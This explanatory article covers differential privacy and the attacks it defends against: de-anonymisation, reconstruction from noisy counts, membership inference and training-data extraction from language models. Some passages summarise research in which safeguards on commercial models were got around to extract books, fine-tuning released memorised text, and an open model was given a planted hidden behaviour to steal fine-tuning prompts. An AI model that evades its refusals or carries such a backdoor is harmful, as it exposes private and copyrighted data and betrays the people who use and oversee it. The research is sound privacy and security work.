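# Differential privacy as a guarantee against any attacker, and its use when training data cannot be shared

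## What does it mean to use a training dataset while keeping it private?

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on computations that use personal records. Roughly, it limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of each possible output. Four computer scientists published the definition in 2006, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. Machine-learning researchers use it when training models. The typical user is an organisation that wants to publish something computed from its data but must withhold the data itself because of privacy law, a contract, copyright, security or commercial secrecy.

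A hospital might have 10,000 patient records, one per patient. Each record holds a name, a date of birth, a postcode, some test results, and whether doctors eventually diagnosed a particular heart condition. The hospital wants to publish a diagnostic model that lets other clinics enter a new patient's age and test results and get back the probability that the patient has the condition. The hospital is the *data holder*, and the records are its *training dataset*. A *mechanism* is any randomised procedure that turns the records into something publishable, such as a trained model or a table with random errors added.

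A model of this kind is a formula with many adjustable numbers in it, called weights. A small one might have a few thousand, a large language model billions. Training means finding good values for them, usually by gradient descent. The training program starts from random weights, runs a small batch of records through the formula, and scores how far the predicted probabilities fall from the actual diagnoses. Calculus then gives a *gradient* for each record: a list with one number per weight, which measures how fast the error on that record would grow if that weight went up slightly. The program averages the gradients g₁ to g_B over the B records in the batch and moves all the weights w a small step η (the learning rate) the other way:

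w ← w − η · (g₁ + … + g_B) / B

The training algorithm then takes another batch, and so on for thousands of steps. The final weights are computed from the patients' records, and each record has changed them in its own way many times. An attacker can therefore sometimes work backwards from the weights to information about the records, even though nobody deliberately copied a patient's data into the model.

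### What the hospital could release

The model is only one of the things the hospital might publish:

- The records, with names and other identifiers taken out.
- Statistics, such as how many patients over 60 have the condition.
- Synthetic records, meaning invented patients that a program generates to resemble the real ones statistically.
- Model answers. The hospital keeps the model on its own server, and clinics send questions and get probabilities back.
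- Model weights, as a file that anyone can download, run and take apart. The hospital can't recall it afterwards.

*De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, gives federal agencies similar options, plus a protected enclave where approved researchers can work on the data without taking them away. The researchers will still eventually want to take a result out of the enclave.

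The attacker is anyone who sees the release and tries to learn something about a person in the dataset, such as a criminal, an insurer, an employer or a former spouse. Attackers usually already know something from other sources, called their *side information*, and the hospital has no way to list it. In the lecture slides *The Privacy of Secured Computations*, Smith (2015), who co-wrote the 2006 definition, says the central difficulty is that the data holder cannot assume it knows what the users of its statistics can look up elsewhere.

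Encryption and access controls keep strangers out of the database, but they don't address the hospital's problem, which comes from what it plans to publish. Dwork points out in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that privacy remains a challenge here even when the data holder has solved every problem of access and control.

### Why removing the names is not enough

For decades, as Garfinkel and colleagues recount, data holders thought it was enough to remove identifying information. In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency gave researchers hospital data with that information removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, matched the data to a public voter list and found the records of the state's governor. In a later study, *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, she identified patients without a voter list, using newspaper stories about hospital visits in Washington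 State to find the matching anonymised health record 43% of the time.

If the dates of birth of the hospital's 10,000 patients are spread evenly over 80 years, there are about 29,200 possible dates, and roughly seven in ten patients have one that nobody else in the file shares. Deleting dates of birth and postcodes too would stop the voter-list attack, but the remaining data could still reveal things about patients.

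The Netflix data show why removing names isn't enough to keep a dataset private. On 2 October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars for a better film recommender and gave contestants 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers. The file had no names or demographic details, only an arbitrary number for each subscriber and the films, star ratings and dates. Netflix assured the public that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify their own records, since it had published a small sample and altered some of the data.

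Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, worked out how much an attacker would need to know to find a given subscriber's row. Their attacker knows a few films that the target watched, with approximate ratings and dates. The attacker scores every row in the file by adding up points for matching films, with more points for closer ratings and dates. Each film's points are weighted by 1/log(number of subscribers who rated it), so an obscure film counts for more than a blockbuster. The attacker picks the highest-scoring row if it beats the runner-up by at least 1.5 standard deviations of the scores, and otherwise gives up.

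An attacker who knows eight of a subscriber's film ratings and their dates can single out 99% of subscribers in the Netflix Prize dataset, even if two of the ratings are completely wrong and the dates are off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days are enough to identify 68%. Without any dates, an attacker who is right about six out of eight films, all outside the 500 most-rated, can still identify 84%. This is possible because each subscriber has rated only a tiny fraction of the catalogue, and most subscribers' records don't closely resemble anyone else's.

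Those percentages come from a simulation in which the attacker's knowledge was itself drawn from the Netflix file. To test the attack with real outside information, Narayanan and Shmatikov took a few dozen users of the public film site IMDb and looked for them among the Netflix rows. They found two, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up; for nearly everyone else the gap was at most 2. They couldn't confirm the two identities, and the sample was too small to show what share of IMDb users an attacker could find, but gaps that large are very hard to attribute to chance. One of the two rows contained ratings that pointed to the person's politics and religion, which the public IMDb ratings did not.

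Narayanan and Shmatikov compared two acquaintances' rows in the Netflix data with their real accounts and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had been changed for one and 5 of 229 for the other. Heavier alteration would have weakened the attack, but it would also have damaged the correlations between films that contestants needed. Netflix had no identifying column to delete either, because any film becomes an identifier once the attacker knows that the target watched it. The hospital's test results and admission dates can identify patients in the same way. For example, a patient's manager knows which two weeks she was off sick and could match them to her admission dates.

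In 2008, the attack on Netflix ratings took specialists and a purpose-built algorithm. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated it with AI agents that had only general instructions in plain English. Given two noisy ratings and a pool of 1,000 Netflix subscribers, an agent built on GPT-5 picked the right row 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the 2008 method, depending on its settings. Claude 4.5 scored 53.3%, with large swings between runs. Both models have since been superseded. Attackers also no longer need neat tables. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave a web-searching agent profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names, handles and links removed. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These users had all publicly linked to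 their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who were trying to hide.

A more basic problem with free text is that software misses names. In one test described in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), a neural network trained on one set of clinical notes found 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while older dictionary-based tools found 97%.

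### Rebuilding the records from noisy counts

Even if the hospital releases only totals and never rows, the totals can reveal information about individual people. Smith gives the example of a university department's average salary, published before and after a professor resigns. Anyone who knows the size of the department can work out the professor's salary from the two averages. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that adding a small error to each published number does not prevent this kind of leak if the data holder answers too many questions too accurately.

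Suppose the hospital has four patients, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, and only Ana and Ben have the heart condition. The attacker knows who the four patients are but not which of them have the condition, and can ask how many people in a group have it. To protect its patients, the hospital publishes answers that can be off by 1 in either direction, and the attacker knows this rule.

| Group | True count | Published count | What the attacker can conclude |
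|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla | 2 | 3 | At least 2 are ill |
| Ana, Ben, Dev | 2 | 3 | At least 2 are ill |
| Ana, Carla, Dev | 1 | 0 | At most 1 is ill |
| Ben, Carla, Dev | 1 | 0 | At most 1 is ill |

Every published number is wrong, but the attacker can still recover the whole database. Suppose Ana were healthy. Then the first answer would require Ben and Carla to be ill, and the second would require Ben and Dev to be ill. But the last group, which consists of Ben, Carla and Dev, contains at most one ill person, so Ana must be ill. The same reasoning with the third group, which consists of Ana, Carla and Dev, shows that Ben is ill. The third group also contains at most one ill person, and Ana is ill, so Carla and Dev are healthy.

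The errors in this example happened to leave only one possibility, though other errors of the same size would have left several. Dinur and Nissim's theorem holds for any pattern of errors. In the version given in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020), the attacker asks how many patients are ill in every possible group of the n patients and receives answers that are each off by at most E. The attacker then picks any assignment of "ill" and "healthy" whose counts are all within E of the answers. At least one exists, because the true assignment qualifies. Whichever assignment the attacker picks, it is wrong about at most 4E patients.

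Suppose the guess marks more than 2E ill patients as healthy. The attacker asked how many patients in exactly that group are ill. The true count is more than 2E, while the guess implies zero. These can't both lie within E of the published answer, so the attacker would have rejected the guess. The same argument applies to healthy patients marked as ill, so the guess contains at most 2E mistakes of each kind.

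Even if the hospital's counts are off by up to 500 patients, an error of 5%, the attacker would still get at least 8,000 of the 10,000 diagnoses right. But the attack requires 2 to the power 10,000 questions, a number with more than 3,000 digits, so no one could carry it out.

Dinur and Nissim's second attack is the practical one. It replaces the search through all assignments with linear programming, a fast, standard method for solving systems of inequalities, and it needs only about as many random questions as a constant multiple of n. But it needs more accurate answers than the first attack, with errors well below √n, which for the hospital is 100 patients, or 1% of the file. Below that threshold, the number of patients the attacker gets wrong grows only with the square of the error.

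These questions don't have to name anyone. As Cohen and colleagues stress, the attacker can define groups by ordinary attributes such as age or eye colour, and many natural families of statistics have enough variety for the attack to work, though some, such as simple histograms, don't. Some of the same researchers used the approach to recover data from Diffix, a commercial query system designed to prevent reconstruction with less noise than the theory calls for.

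Blocking reconstruction doesn't guarantee privacy, either. Suppose the hospital discards a random half of its records and computes every count from the other half, scaled up. No attacker can reconstruct three quarters of the diagnoses, because half of them are gone, but the published counts may still expose everything about the 5,000 patients who remain. A data holder that defends against one known attack at a time can always be left open to another, which is a good reason to define "private" first.

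### How the 2006 definition came about

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about an individual that someone couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can meet a natural formal version of this goal, because people can combine what it reveals with side information. Smith gives the standard example of an employer who knows that a job applicant smokes, reads a public health study linking smoking to cancer, and decides not to hire the applicant. The study harms the applicant whether or not it includes the applicant's own record.

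Reconstruction attacks showed that every useful statistic causes some loss of privacy and that the losses add up. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017) describes how the concept developed through three papers after Dinur and Nissim's result. The first two, by Dwork and Nissim and then by Blum, Dwork, McSherry and Nissim, limited the number of questions users could ask. If users ask fewer questions than the number of records, n, the data holder can protect privacy with noise smaller than √n, which is less than the chance variation a count already has. Those papers measured privacy against an attacker who already knew every record except one.

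The third was Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. They kept the trusted server, which holds the data and adds random noise to its answers, and extended the method from sums to any numerical function of the database. They also replaced the earlier definition with a simpler one that compares the server's outputs on two databases differing in a single row, and that holds against an attacker with any amount of prior knowledge. They called the property ε-indistinguishability, and the name "differential privacy" came soon afterwards. The paper appeared in March 2006, seven months before Netflix released its file, so the Netflix episode played no part in it, although writers on the subject often cite it as the motivation.

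In 2018 the Census Bureau carried out a large reconstruction attack of its own. Cohen and colleagues report that the result motivated the Bureau's decision to use differential privacy for data from the 2020 census.

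## What can an attacker learn from a model when its training data are withheld?

The reconstruction attacks described above work on published counts, which are simple sums over the records. A model's weights depend on the records in a much more complicated way. A large model mostly keeps general patterns from its training data, but it also stores some records in enough detail that an attacker can detect that they were in the training data, fill in their missing parts or copy them out.

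### Why models memorise

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) defined memorisation for any classifier. A learning algorithm memorises an example's label if the model it trains on the full dataset predicts that label, but a model trained without that example probably would not.

Suppose one of the hospital's 10,000 patients is Elena, aged 34, who has a rare inherited disorder. Her test results look reassuring, but her doctors diagnosed the heart condition, and nobody else in the file resembles her. A model trained without her record predicts that patients like her are healthy, but including her record in training corrects the prediction for her. Only her record could have supplied the right answer, so the weights must contain some information about it.

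A good training algorithm does this for a reason. Feldman's explanation is that real datasets have a "long tail": many small groups of unusual cases, each rare, which together make up a sizeable share of the whole. When a group appears only once in the training data, the algorithm can't tell whether it is a freak that will never recur or a group that makes up one in 10,000 future patients. Memorising the label does little harm in the first case and helps in the second. Feldman proved that an algorithm which doesn't memorise pays a price in accuracy:

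extra error ≥ τ₁ × (number of one-off training examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected share of future cases that belong to a given group seen exactly once in training. If τ₁ is 1 in 10,000 and the model misdiagnoses 500 of the hospital's patients who were each the only training example from their group, its error rate on future patients will be at least 5 percentage points higher than the best possible algorithm's. So memorising matters most for the records of unusual patients, who are also the easiest to recognise.

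The theorem concerns labels and assumes that the data fall into many small, separate groups. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear whether the theorem applies to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument by suggesting that a model may also benefit from combining memorised rare examples in new cases. Neither result explains why language models can recite whole pages, which seems to happen more because the text is repeated in the training data than because it is rare.

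### Four kinds of attack

| Attack | What the attacker has | What the attacker wants | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A complete record | To know whether it was in the training set | Answers, usually with probabilities |
| Attribute inference | Part of a record | The missing part, such as a diagnosis | Answers |
| Reconstruction | Usually the weights, and some knowledge of how training went | An approximate copy of the training records | Usually the weights |
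| Extraction | A few opening words, or nothing | Training text or images, exact or nearly so | Answers, though weights make it easier |

Membership inference can reveal sensitive information, though it sounds the least harmful because the attacker already holds the record. If the hospital had trained its model only on patients of its HIV clinic, knowing that someone was in the training set would reveal their diagnosis. Membership is also the hardest thing to hide. An attacker who gets a model to reproduce a training record learns that the record was in the training set, so a release that hid membership would also prevent extraction.

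### A membership test on the hospital model

An insurer has Elena's full record from another source and wants to know whether the hospital trained its public model on it. The insurer enters her age and test results into the model, which gives a 61% probability of the heart condition. The *loss*, the error score that training reduces, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. Elena has the condition, so her loss is 0.5.

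By itself that number means little, because any decent model might have got her right. The insurer therefore trains 128 similar models on patient records from elsewhere and adds Elena's record to half of the training sets. Suppose her loss averages 2.3 under the models that never saw her record and 0.8 under those that did, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both groups. The hospital's 0.5 is then 3 standard deviations below the "without" average and half a standard deviation below the "with" average. If both groups follow a bell curve, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

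exp(−0.5²/2) / exp(−3²/2) = 0.88 / 0.011 ≈ 79

A loss this low is about 79 times as likely if the hospital used her record as if it did not. Comparing these likelihoods is called the *likelihood ratio attack*, one of the strongest known. It needs the hospital model's answers and some similar data, but not the model's weights.

Frank, aged 71, is a textbook case. His loss is 0.1 under every model, whether or not it was trained on his record, so his ratio is about 1 and the insurer learns nothing. An insurer who treated a low loss alone as a sign of membership would have named Frank with more confidence than Elena.

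### Why false alarms matter more than average accuracy

The insurer can make two kinds of mistake, which Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, define in the usual way. A false alarm is a guess that the hospital used a record when it didn't. A missed detection is the opposite. Suppose the insurer tests a million local residents, of whom 10,000 are in the file, and can choose between two attacks:

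| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients caught | 50% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 0.01% |
| Patients named | 5,000 | 500 |
| Other residents named | 99,000 | 99 |
| Share of names that are right | 5% | 83% |

On an equal mix of patients and outsiders, attack A is right 70% of the time and attack B 52.5%, barely better than guessing. But attack A's list is useless, while attack B exposes 500 people with little doubt. Average measures don't reflect this difference. The most common is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An informative study also reports how many members the attack catches at a false-alarm rate of 1% or less.

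### Membership inference on language models

Training 128 copies of a large language model is too expensive for most researchers, so many have used cheaper attacks that need only the target model. These often do no better than guessing. Some seemed to work when tested by comparing old documents with newer ones, but simple classifiers could tell those documents apart without using the model.

In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights each, on random halves of a collection of web text. In the largest experiments, each model was trained on about 50 million documents. Under normal conditions, with one pass over the data and an amount of text matched to the model's size, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. More passes raised it. For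 a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. This matters for the hospital because developers of small models usually train on their records for many passes.

They also retrained a 302-million-weight model 127 times on the same half a million documents, changing only the random seed that sets their order, and attacked every copy. The AUC stayed close to 0.752, but the verdicts on individual documents varied between copies. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the verdicts on 18.4% of the training documents were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. Part of the reason may be that documents seen late in training are easier to detect, and the order differed between copies. Hayes and colleagues conclude that even a correct verdict on such a document isn't reliable evidence of whether it was in the training data. That would reassure Elena only a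 little, because the hospital releases one model, and her record may be among those that this model exposes.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, got closer to the ideal comparison. They used the OLMo 2 models, for which the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data, settings and data order. They re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of training for the one-billion-weight version (a token is a word or part of one), swapping in one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The comparison was the institute's own model, which was trained on the same data in the same order except for the swaps, and so not on the inserted documents.

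The main comparison used documents that were new to the model and that it then saw once. Even with the twin model, which no real attacker would have, the basic test had an AUC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false-alarm rate, where random guessing would catch 1%. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of text caught 31.4%. An attacker who retrained the model from the public recipe would get most of the benefit of having the twin, while attacks with no comparison model had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5. Ordinary learning can confuse the results, because scientific papers that had not been inserted also became more probable, and this increase was larger than the extra gain from being inserted.

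Repetition again made papers easier to detect, and somewhere between four and eight copies, the test began to catch most of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. Combining evidence across documents also helped. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that the inserted group was in the training data, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Similarly, someone who wrote a dozen messages in a training set might be easier to detect than any one message, though Banaei and colleagues didn't group documents by author. After further training to turn the model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

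### Guessing the missing part of a medical record

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model much like one a hospital might release. It was trained on MIMIC-IV, a research collection of de-identified hospital records, and generates sequences of medical codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. They took part of a real patient's record, removed anything that directly named a sensitive condition, gave the result to the model, and checked whether the model's continuations contained that condition.

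The AUC for infectious disease, substance abuse and mental health diagnoses was 0.55 to 0.62 with only demographic details such as age and sex, and 0.72 to 0.75 with the first 50 codes of the record. The team also counted the patients for whom more than 30% of continuations included the sensitive diagnosis. With 50 codes, 202 patients passed this threshold for mental health, and 72% of them had a mental health diagnosis, compared with 6% of patients overall. The test missed nearly nine in ten patients with a mental health diagnosis.

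These numbers include both memorisation and ordinary medical inference. For one patient, the model predicted HIV because the record showed a very low count of one type of immune cell, which might lead a doctor to suspect it too. For another, a 48-year-old with a history of falls and a short emergency visit, 31% of continuations included alcohol abuse. Tonekaboni and colleagues count the second case as a failure because the record held no clear sign of alcohol abuse, though falls are a plausible clue to heavy drinking. Feldman's definition would settle such cases by retraining the model without the patient and checking whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, the model has learned something about patients in general, as the public health study did about smokers, and leaving the patient out would not have protected them.

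### Copying out the training text

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-2 to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data, some of which appeared in only one document. Milad Nasr and colleagues did the same with ChatGPT in 2023, and the longest passage they extracted word for word was just over 4,000 characters. Researchers have since recovered entire books.

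Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book, about 38 words, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 1 in 1,000, which requires an average probability of about 87% for each correct token. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Starting from the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, the researchers got a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. Google ran a similar test with 50-token passages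 on VaultGemma, its language model trained with differential privacy.

Keeping the weights private does not prevent this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, worked only with the answers of four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. Their best runs recovered these shares of the first Harry Potter novel:

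| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Had to get around safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. All four models have since been superseded. Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and recovered nothing from any of them.

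GPT-4.1's low score partly reflects its refusals, which began after the first chapter. Refusals and output filters can block a passage while leaving it in the weights. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. Given only plot descriptions, the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels released text by more than 30 unrelated authors, but fine-tuning on synthetic text released far less. The books must therefore have been in the weights from the original training.

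A famous novel is a poor proxy for a patient's notes because the web is full of copies and quotations of it. When a record appears only once, an attacker may be able to detect that it was in the training data without being able to recover its text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that their membership attack flagged most strongly, 713 of which were training documents, and calculated the chance that the model would continue each one word for word for 50 tokens. That chance was below about 10⁻⁴³ for most of the documents, and the highest was 0.7%. They found no correlation between how easily a document could be detected and how easily it could be extracted. Recovery is not always this unlikely, since some of the text that Carlini and colleagues recovered from GPT-2 had appeared in a single document.

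### Recovering the data used for fine-tuning

A hospital that wanted a language model for clinical notes would probably download an open model and *fine-tune* it, meaning continue its training on the hospital's own notes, rather than train one from scratch. The private data would then be a small set that the model was trained on recently, and perhaps several times.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered fine-tuning data from OLMo 2, whose fine-tuning set of 939,000 examples is public, so the results could be checked. They generated a million samples from the 13-billion-weight version and looked for the closest training example to each. Comparing the texts by characters found almost no matches, because small differences, such as changed answer options in a maths question, sharply lower the score. Comparing them by meaning found at least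 ten times as many. Some examples were much easier to recover than others, especially those with near-duplicates in the training data. The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 recovered samples. It came close to the original on most benchmarks, but scored 50% against 66% on following instructions.

That result mainly concerns companies that treat their fine-tuning data as a trade secret. A generated question may mean the same as a training question because both follow a common template, and Barbero and colleagues chose their similarity threshold by hand. But a close paraphrase of Elena's notes would expose her as much as a copy would, and a search for exact strings would miss it.

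*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes an attack in which the maker of a downloadable model plants a hidden behaviour in it before release. After another organisation fine-tunes the model on private data, the maker can use that behaviour to extract prompts from the data. The attack recovered 94.9% of the prompts in the best case for the attacker, who knew how each prompt began and how many prompts began the same way, which is more than a real attacker would know.

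An attacker who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can also try to reconstruct the fine-tuning data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, aimed to find data that would work as well for fine-tuning as the original data. An attack that succeeds by that measure could give a competitor a useful dataset without revealing anyone's record.

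### How far these results carry

Hayes and colleagues and Banaei and colleagues tested models with up to about a billion weights, while the leading commercial models are much larger. Attacks on those larger models are often weak on average, but they also use little computation, so their failure is poor evidence of what a stronger attack would find. Every such experiment sets a lower limit on leakage, so auditors also use membership attacks to test claims of differential privacy.

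A data holder also cannot safely predict which records will leak. Rarity, repetition, length, a late place in the training order and chance all seem to matter. The hospital could attack its own model before releasing it and might well find Elena, but finding no leaks would show only that the attacks it had tried failed.

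## What does differential privacy guarantee?

Differential privacy compares two cases that differ only in whether the hospital has the record of Elena, the patient with the rare disorder, among its 10,000. If every release the hospital might publish is almost as likely in one case as in the other, no release can reveal much about her record, because the hospital could easily have published the same thing without it.

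*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) describes differential privacy as a data holder's promise to each person that taking part in a study will not affect them, whatever other data or studies are available. The mathematics supports a slightly weaker promise that taking part will have only a small effect, measured by two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta).

### The definition

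A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and all sets S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- D and D′ are *neighbouring datasets*, which are identical except for one record. For now, take D′ to be D with one record removed, or the other way round.
- M(D) is what comes out when the data holder runs M on D. It can differ from run to run, because M makes random choices.
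- S is any collection of outputs, such as "all counts above 2,000" or "all models that give Elena at least a 60% chance of heart disease".
- Pr is the probability over M's own random choices. The definition treats the patients' data as fixed.
- e^ε is the largest ratio allowed between the two probabilities, where e ≈ 2.718. An ε of 0.1 allows a ratio of 1.11, an ε of 1 allows 2.72, and an ε of 10 allows about 22,000.
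- δ is a small extra allowance. When δ is zero, researchers speak of *pure* differential privacy.

Since D and D′ can swap places, the condition applies in both directions. With δ = 0, adding Elena's record can raise or lower the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε.

Differential privacy is a property of an algorithm, not of a dataset or an output. If a hospital publishes a count of 2,003, nobody can tell from the number whether it is exact or has had random noise added. The guarantee depends on which other numbers the hospital might have published and how likely each one was. Calling a file "differentially private" is therefore a claim about the program that produced it.

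The condition also covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including ones that no hospital will ever hold. The hospital therefore needs a proof that the program satisfies the condition, because it can't establish this by running the program on its own records and inspecting the results.

A mechanism that uses no randomness can't satisfy the condition unless it gives the same output for every dataset. If its outputs on two datasets differ, we can turn one dataset into the other by changing one record at a time, and the output must change at some step. The datasets just before and after that step are neighbours, but an output that is certain on one is impossible on the other.

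### Randomised response

The simplest differentially private mechanism is older than the definition of differential privacy. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. In a common version, each person secretly flips a coin. On tails, they answer the question truthfully. On heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

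Suppose Elena is asked whether she has the heart condition. If she does, she says "yes" with probability 3/4, because she answers truthfully half the time and the second coin makes her say "yes" another quarter of the time. If she doesn't, she says "yes" with probability 1/4. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely if she has the condition, and a "no" is three times as likely if she doesn't. Setting e^ε = 3 gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0.

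Her answer reveals little about her, but the total is still useful. If 2,000 of 10,000 people have the condition, the expected number of "yes" answers is ¾ × 2,000 + ¼ × 8,000 = 3,500. An analyst who doesn't know the true number can estimate it by doubling the number of "yes" answers and subtracting 5,000. The estimate has a standard deviation of about 87 people.

Dwork and colleagues show that, to get a different ε, each person should answer truthfully with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). For ε = 0.5 that is about 62%, and the standard deviation of the estimate rises to about 198 people. Randomising the answers adds this error, but nobody has to trust the organisation that collects them, because it never learns for certain what anyone's true answer is.

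### Adding Laplace noise to a count

The hospital already has the true records, so it can do much better by counting exactly and adding noise once. The amount of noise it needs depends on the count's *sensitivity*, which is the most that one record can change the count. Adding or removing one patient changes this count by at most 1, so its sensitivity is 1.

The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The probability density of a noise value y is

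(1 / 2b) · e^(−|y| / b)

where b is the *scale*, which sets how far the noise spreads. The rule is b = sensitivity / ε. For a count with ε = 0.5, the scale is 2.

Suppose 2,000 patients have the condition, including Elena, so the count without her would be 1,999. The table gives the probability density of the noisy count at a few values, with and without her data.

| Published count | With Elena's record | Without it | Ratio |
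|---|---|---|---|
| 1,995 | 0.0205 | 0.0338 | 0.61 |
| 2,000 | 0.2500 | 0.1516 | 1.65 |
| 2,003 | 0.0558 | 0.0338 | 1.65 |
| 2,020 | 0.000011 | 0.000007 | 1.65 |

The ratio always stays between e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61 and e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. Laplace noise has this property because its curve falls by the same factor with every step away from the centre. Moving the centre by one patient changes |y| / b by at most 1/b = 0.5, so the height of the curve at any point changes by a factor of at most e^0.5. Because this bound holds at every point, it also holds for every set of points, as the definition requires.

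The noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 patients and exceeds 6 patients 5% of the time. Randomised response with the same ε is about 70 times less accurate. The noise doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so a count of two million would be off by the same few patients as a count of 2,000.

The proof treats the noise as an exact real number, but ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it. Ilya Mironov showed that this rounding can make some outputs possible on one dataset and impossible on its neighbour, which breaks the guarantee. Careful implementations avoid this, for example by using whole-number noise.

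### Sensitivity of other statistics

Some statistics have no useful limit on sensitivity until the data holder imposes one. Suppose the hospital wants to publish the average length of stay. One patient might have stayed for a day and another for two years, and the definition covers every record that could be in the file. The hospital can cap each stay at 30 days before adding them up, which gives the total a sensitivity of 30. Adding Laplace noise of scale 60 to the total then gives ε = 0.5. When the total is divided by 10,000 patients, the noise shifts the average by a few minutes. The cap also lowers the average, because it shortens the longest stays.

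When the hospital publishes many numbers together, sensitivity is the total change that one patient can cause across all of them. A table of patients by age group has a sensitivity of 1 however many groups it has, because each patient is in only one group. If the hospital adds noise of scale 2 to every entry, the whole table has ε = 0.5. A list of 100 overlapping counts, such as smokers, diabetics and women over 60, could have a sensitivity of 100, because one patient might be in all of them. Each count would then need noise of scale 200 for the same guarantee.

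### What delta allows

So far δ has been zero. A positive δ permits better accuracy, but a careless choice of δ makes the guarantee worthless.

A mechanism that picks one of the hospital's n patients at random and publishes that patient's full record, including the name, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. If a stranger's record replaces Elena's in the dataset, the mechanism picks the changed row with probability 1/n. Otherwise it publishes one of the records that the two datasets share, each of which is equally likely in both. The probability of any set of outputs therefore differs by at most 1/n between the two datasets. For the hospital, δ is only 0.0001, yet every run exposes one person's full record.

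A mechanism might publish Elena's record with probability 1/10,000 when she is in the data and with probability zero when she isn't. The difference between these probabilities is tiny, but their ratio is infinite, so no finite ε allows it when δ = 0. Dwork and colleagues used this example in 2006 to explain why a privacy definition should limit the ratio between probabilities as well as the difference.

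δ must therefore be far smaller than 1/n. Consider the related mechanism that publishes each record independently with probability δ. On average it exposes nδ patients per run. With δ = 1/n that is one patient every time, while with δ = 10⁻⁶ the hospital would expose someone in about one run in 100. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, describes δ as a failure probability and suggests 10⁻⁶ or less, alongside an ε of about 1.

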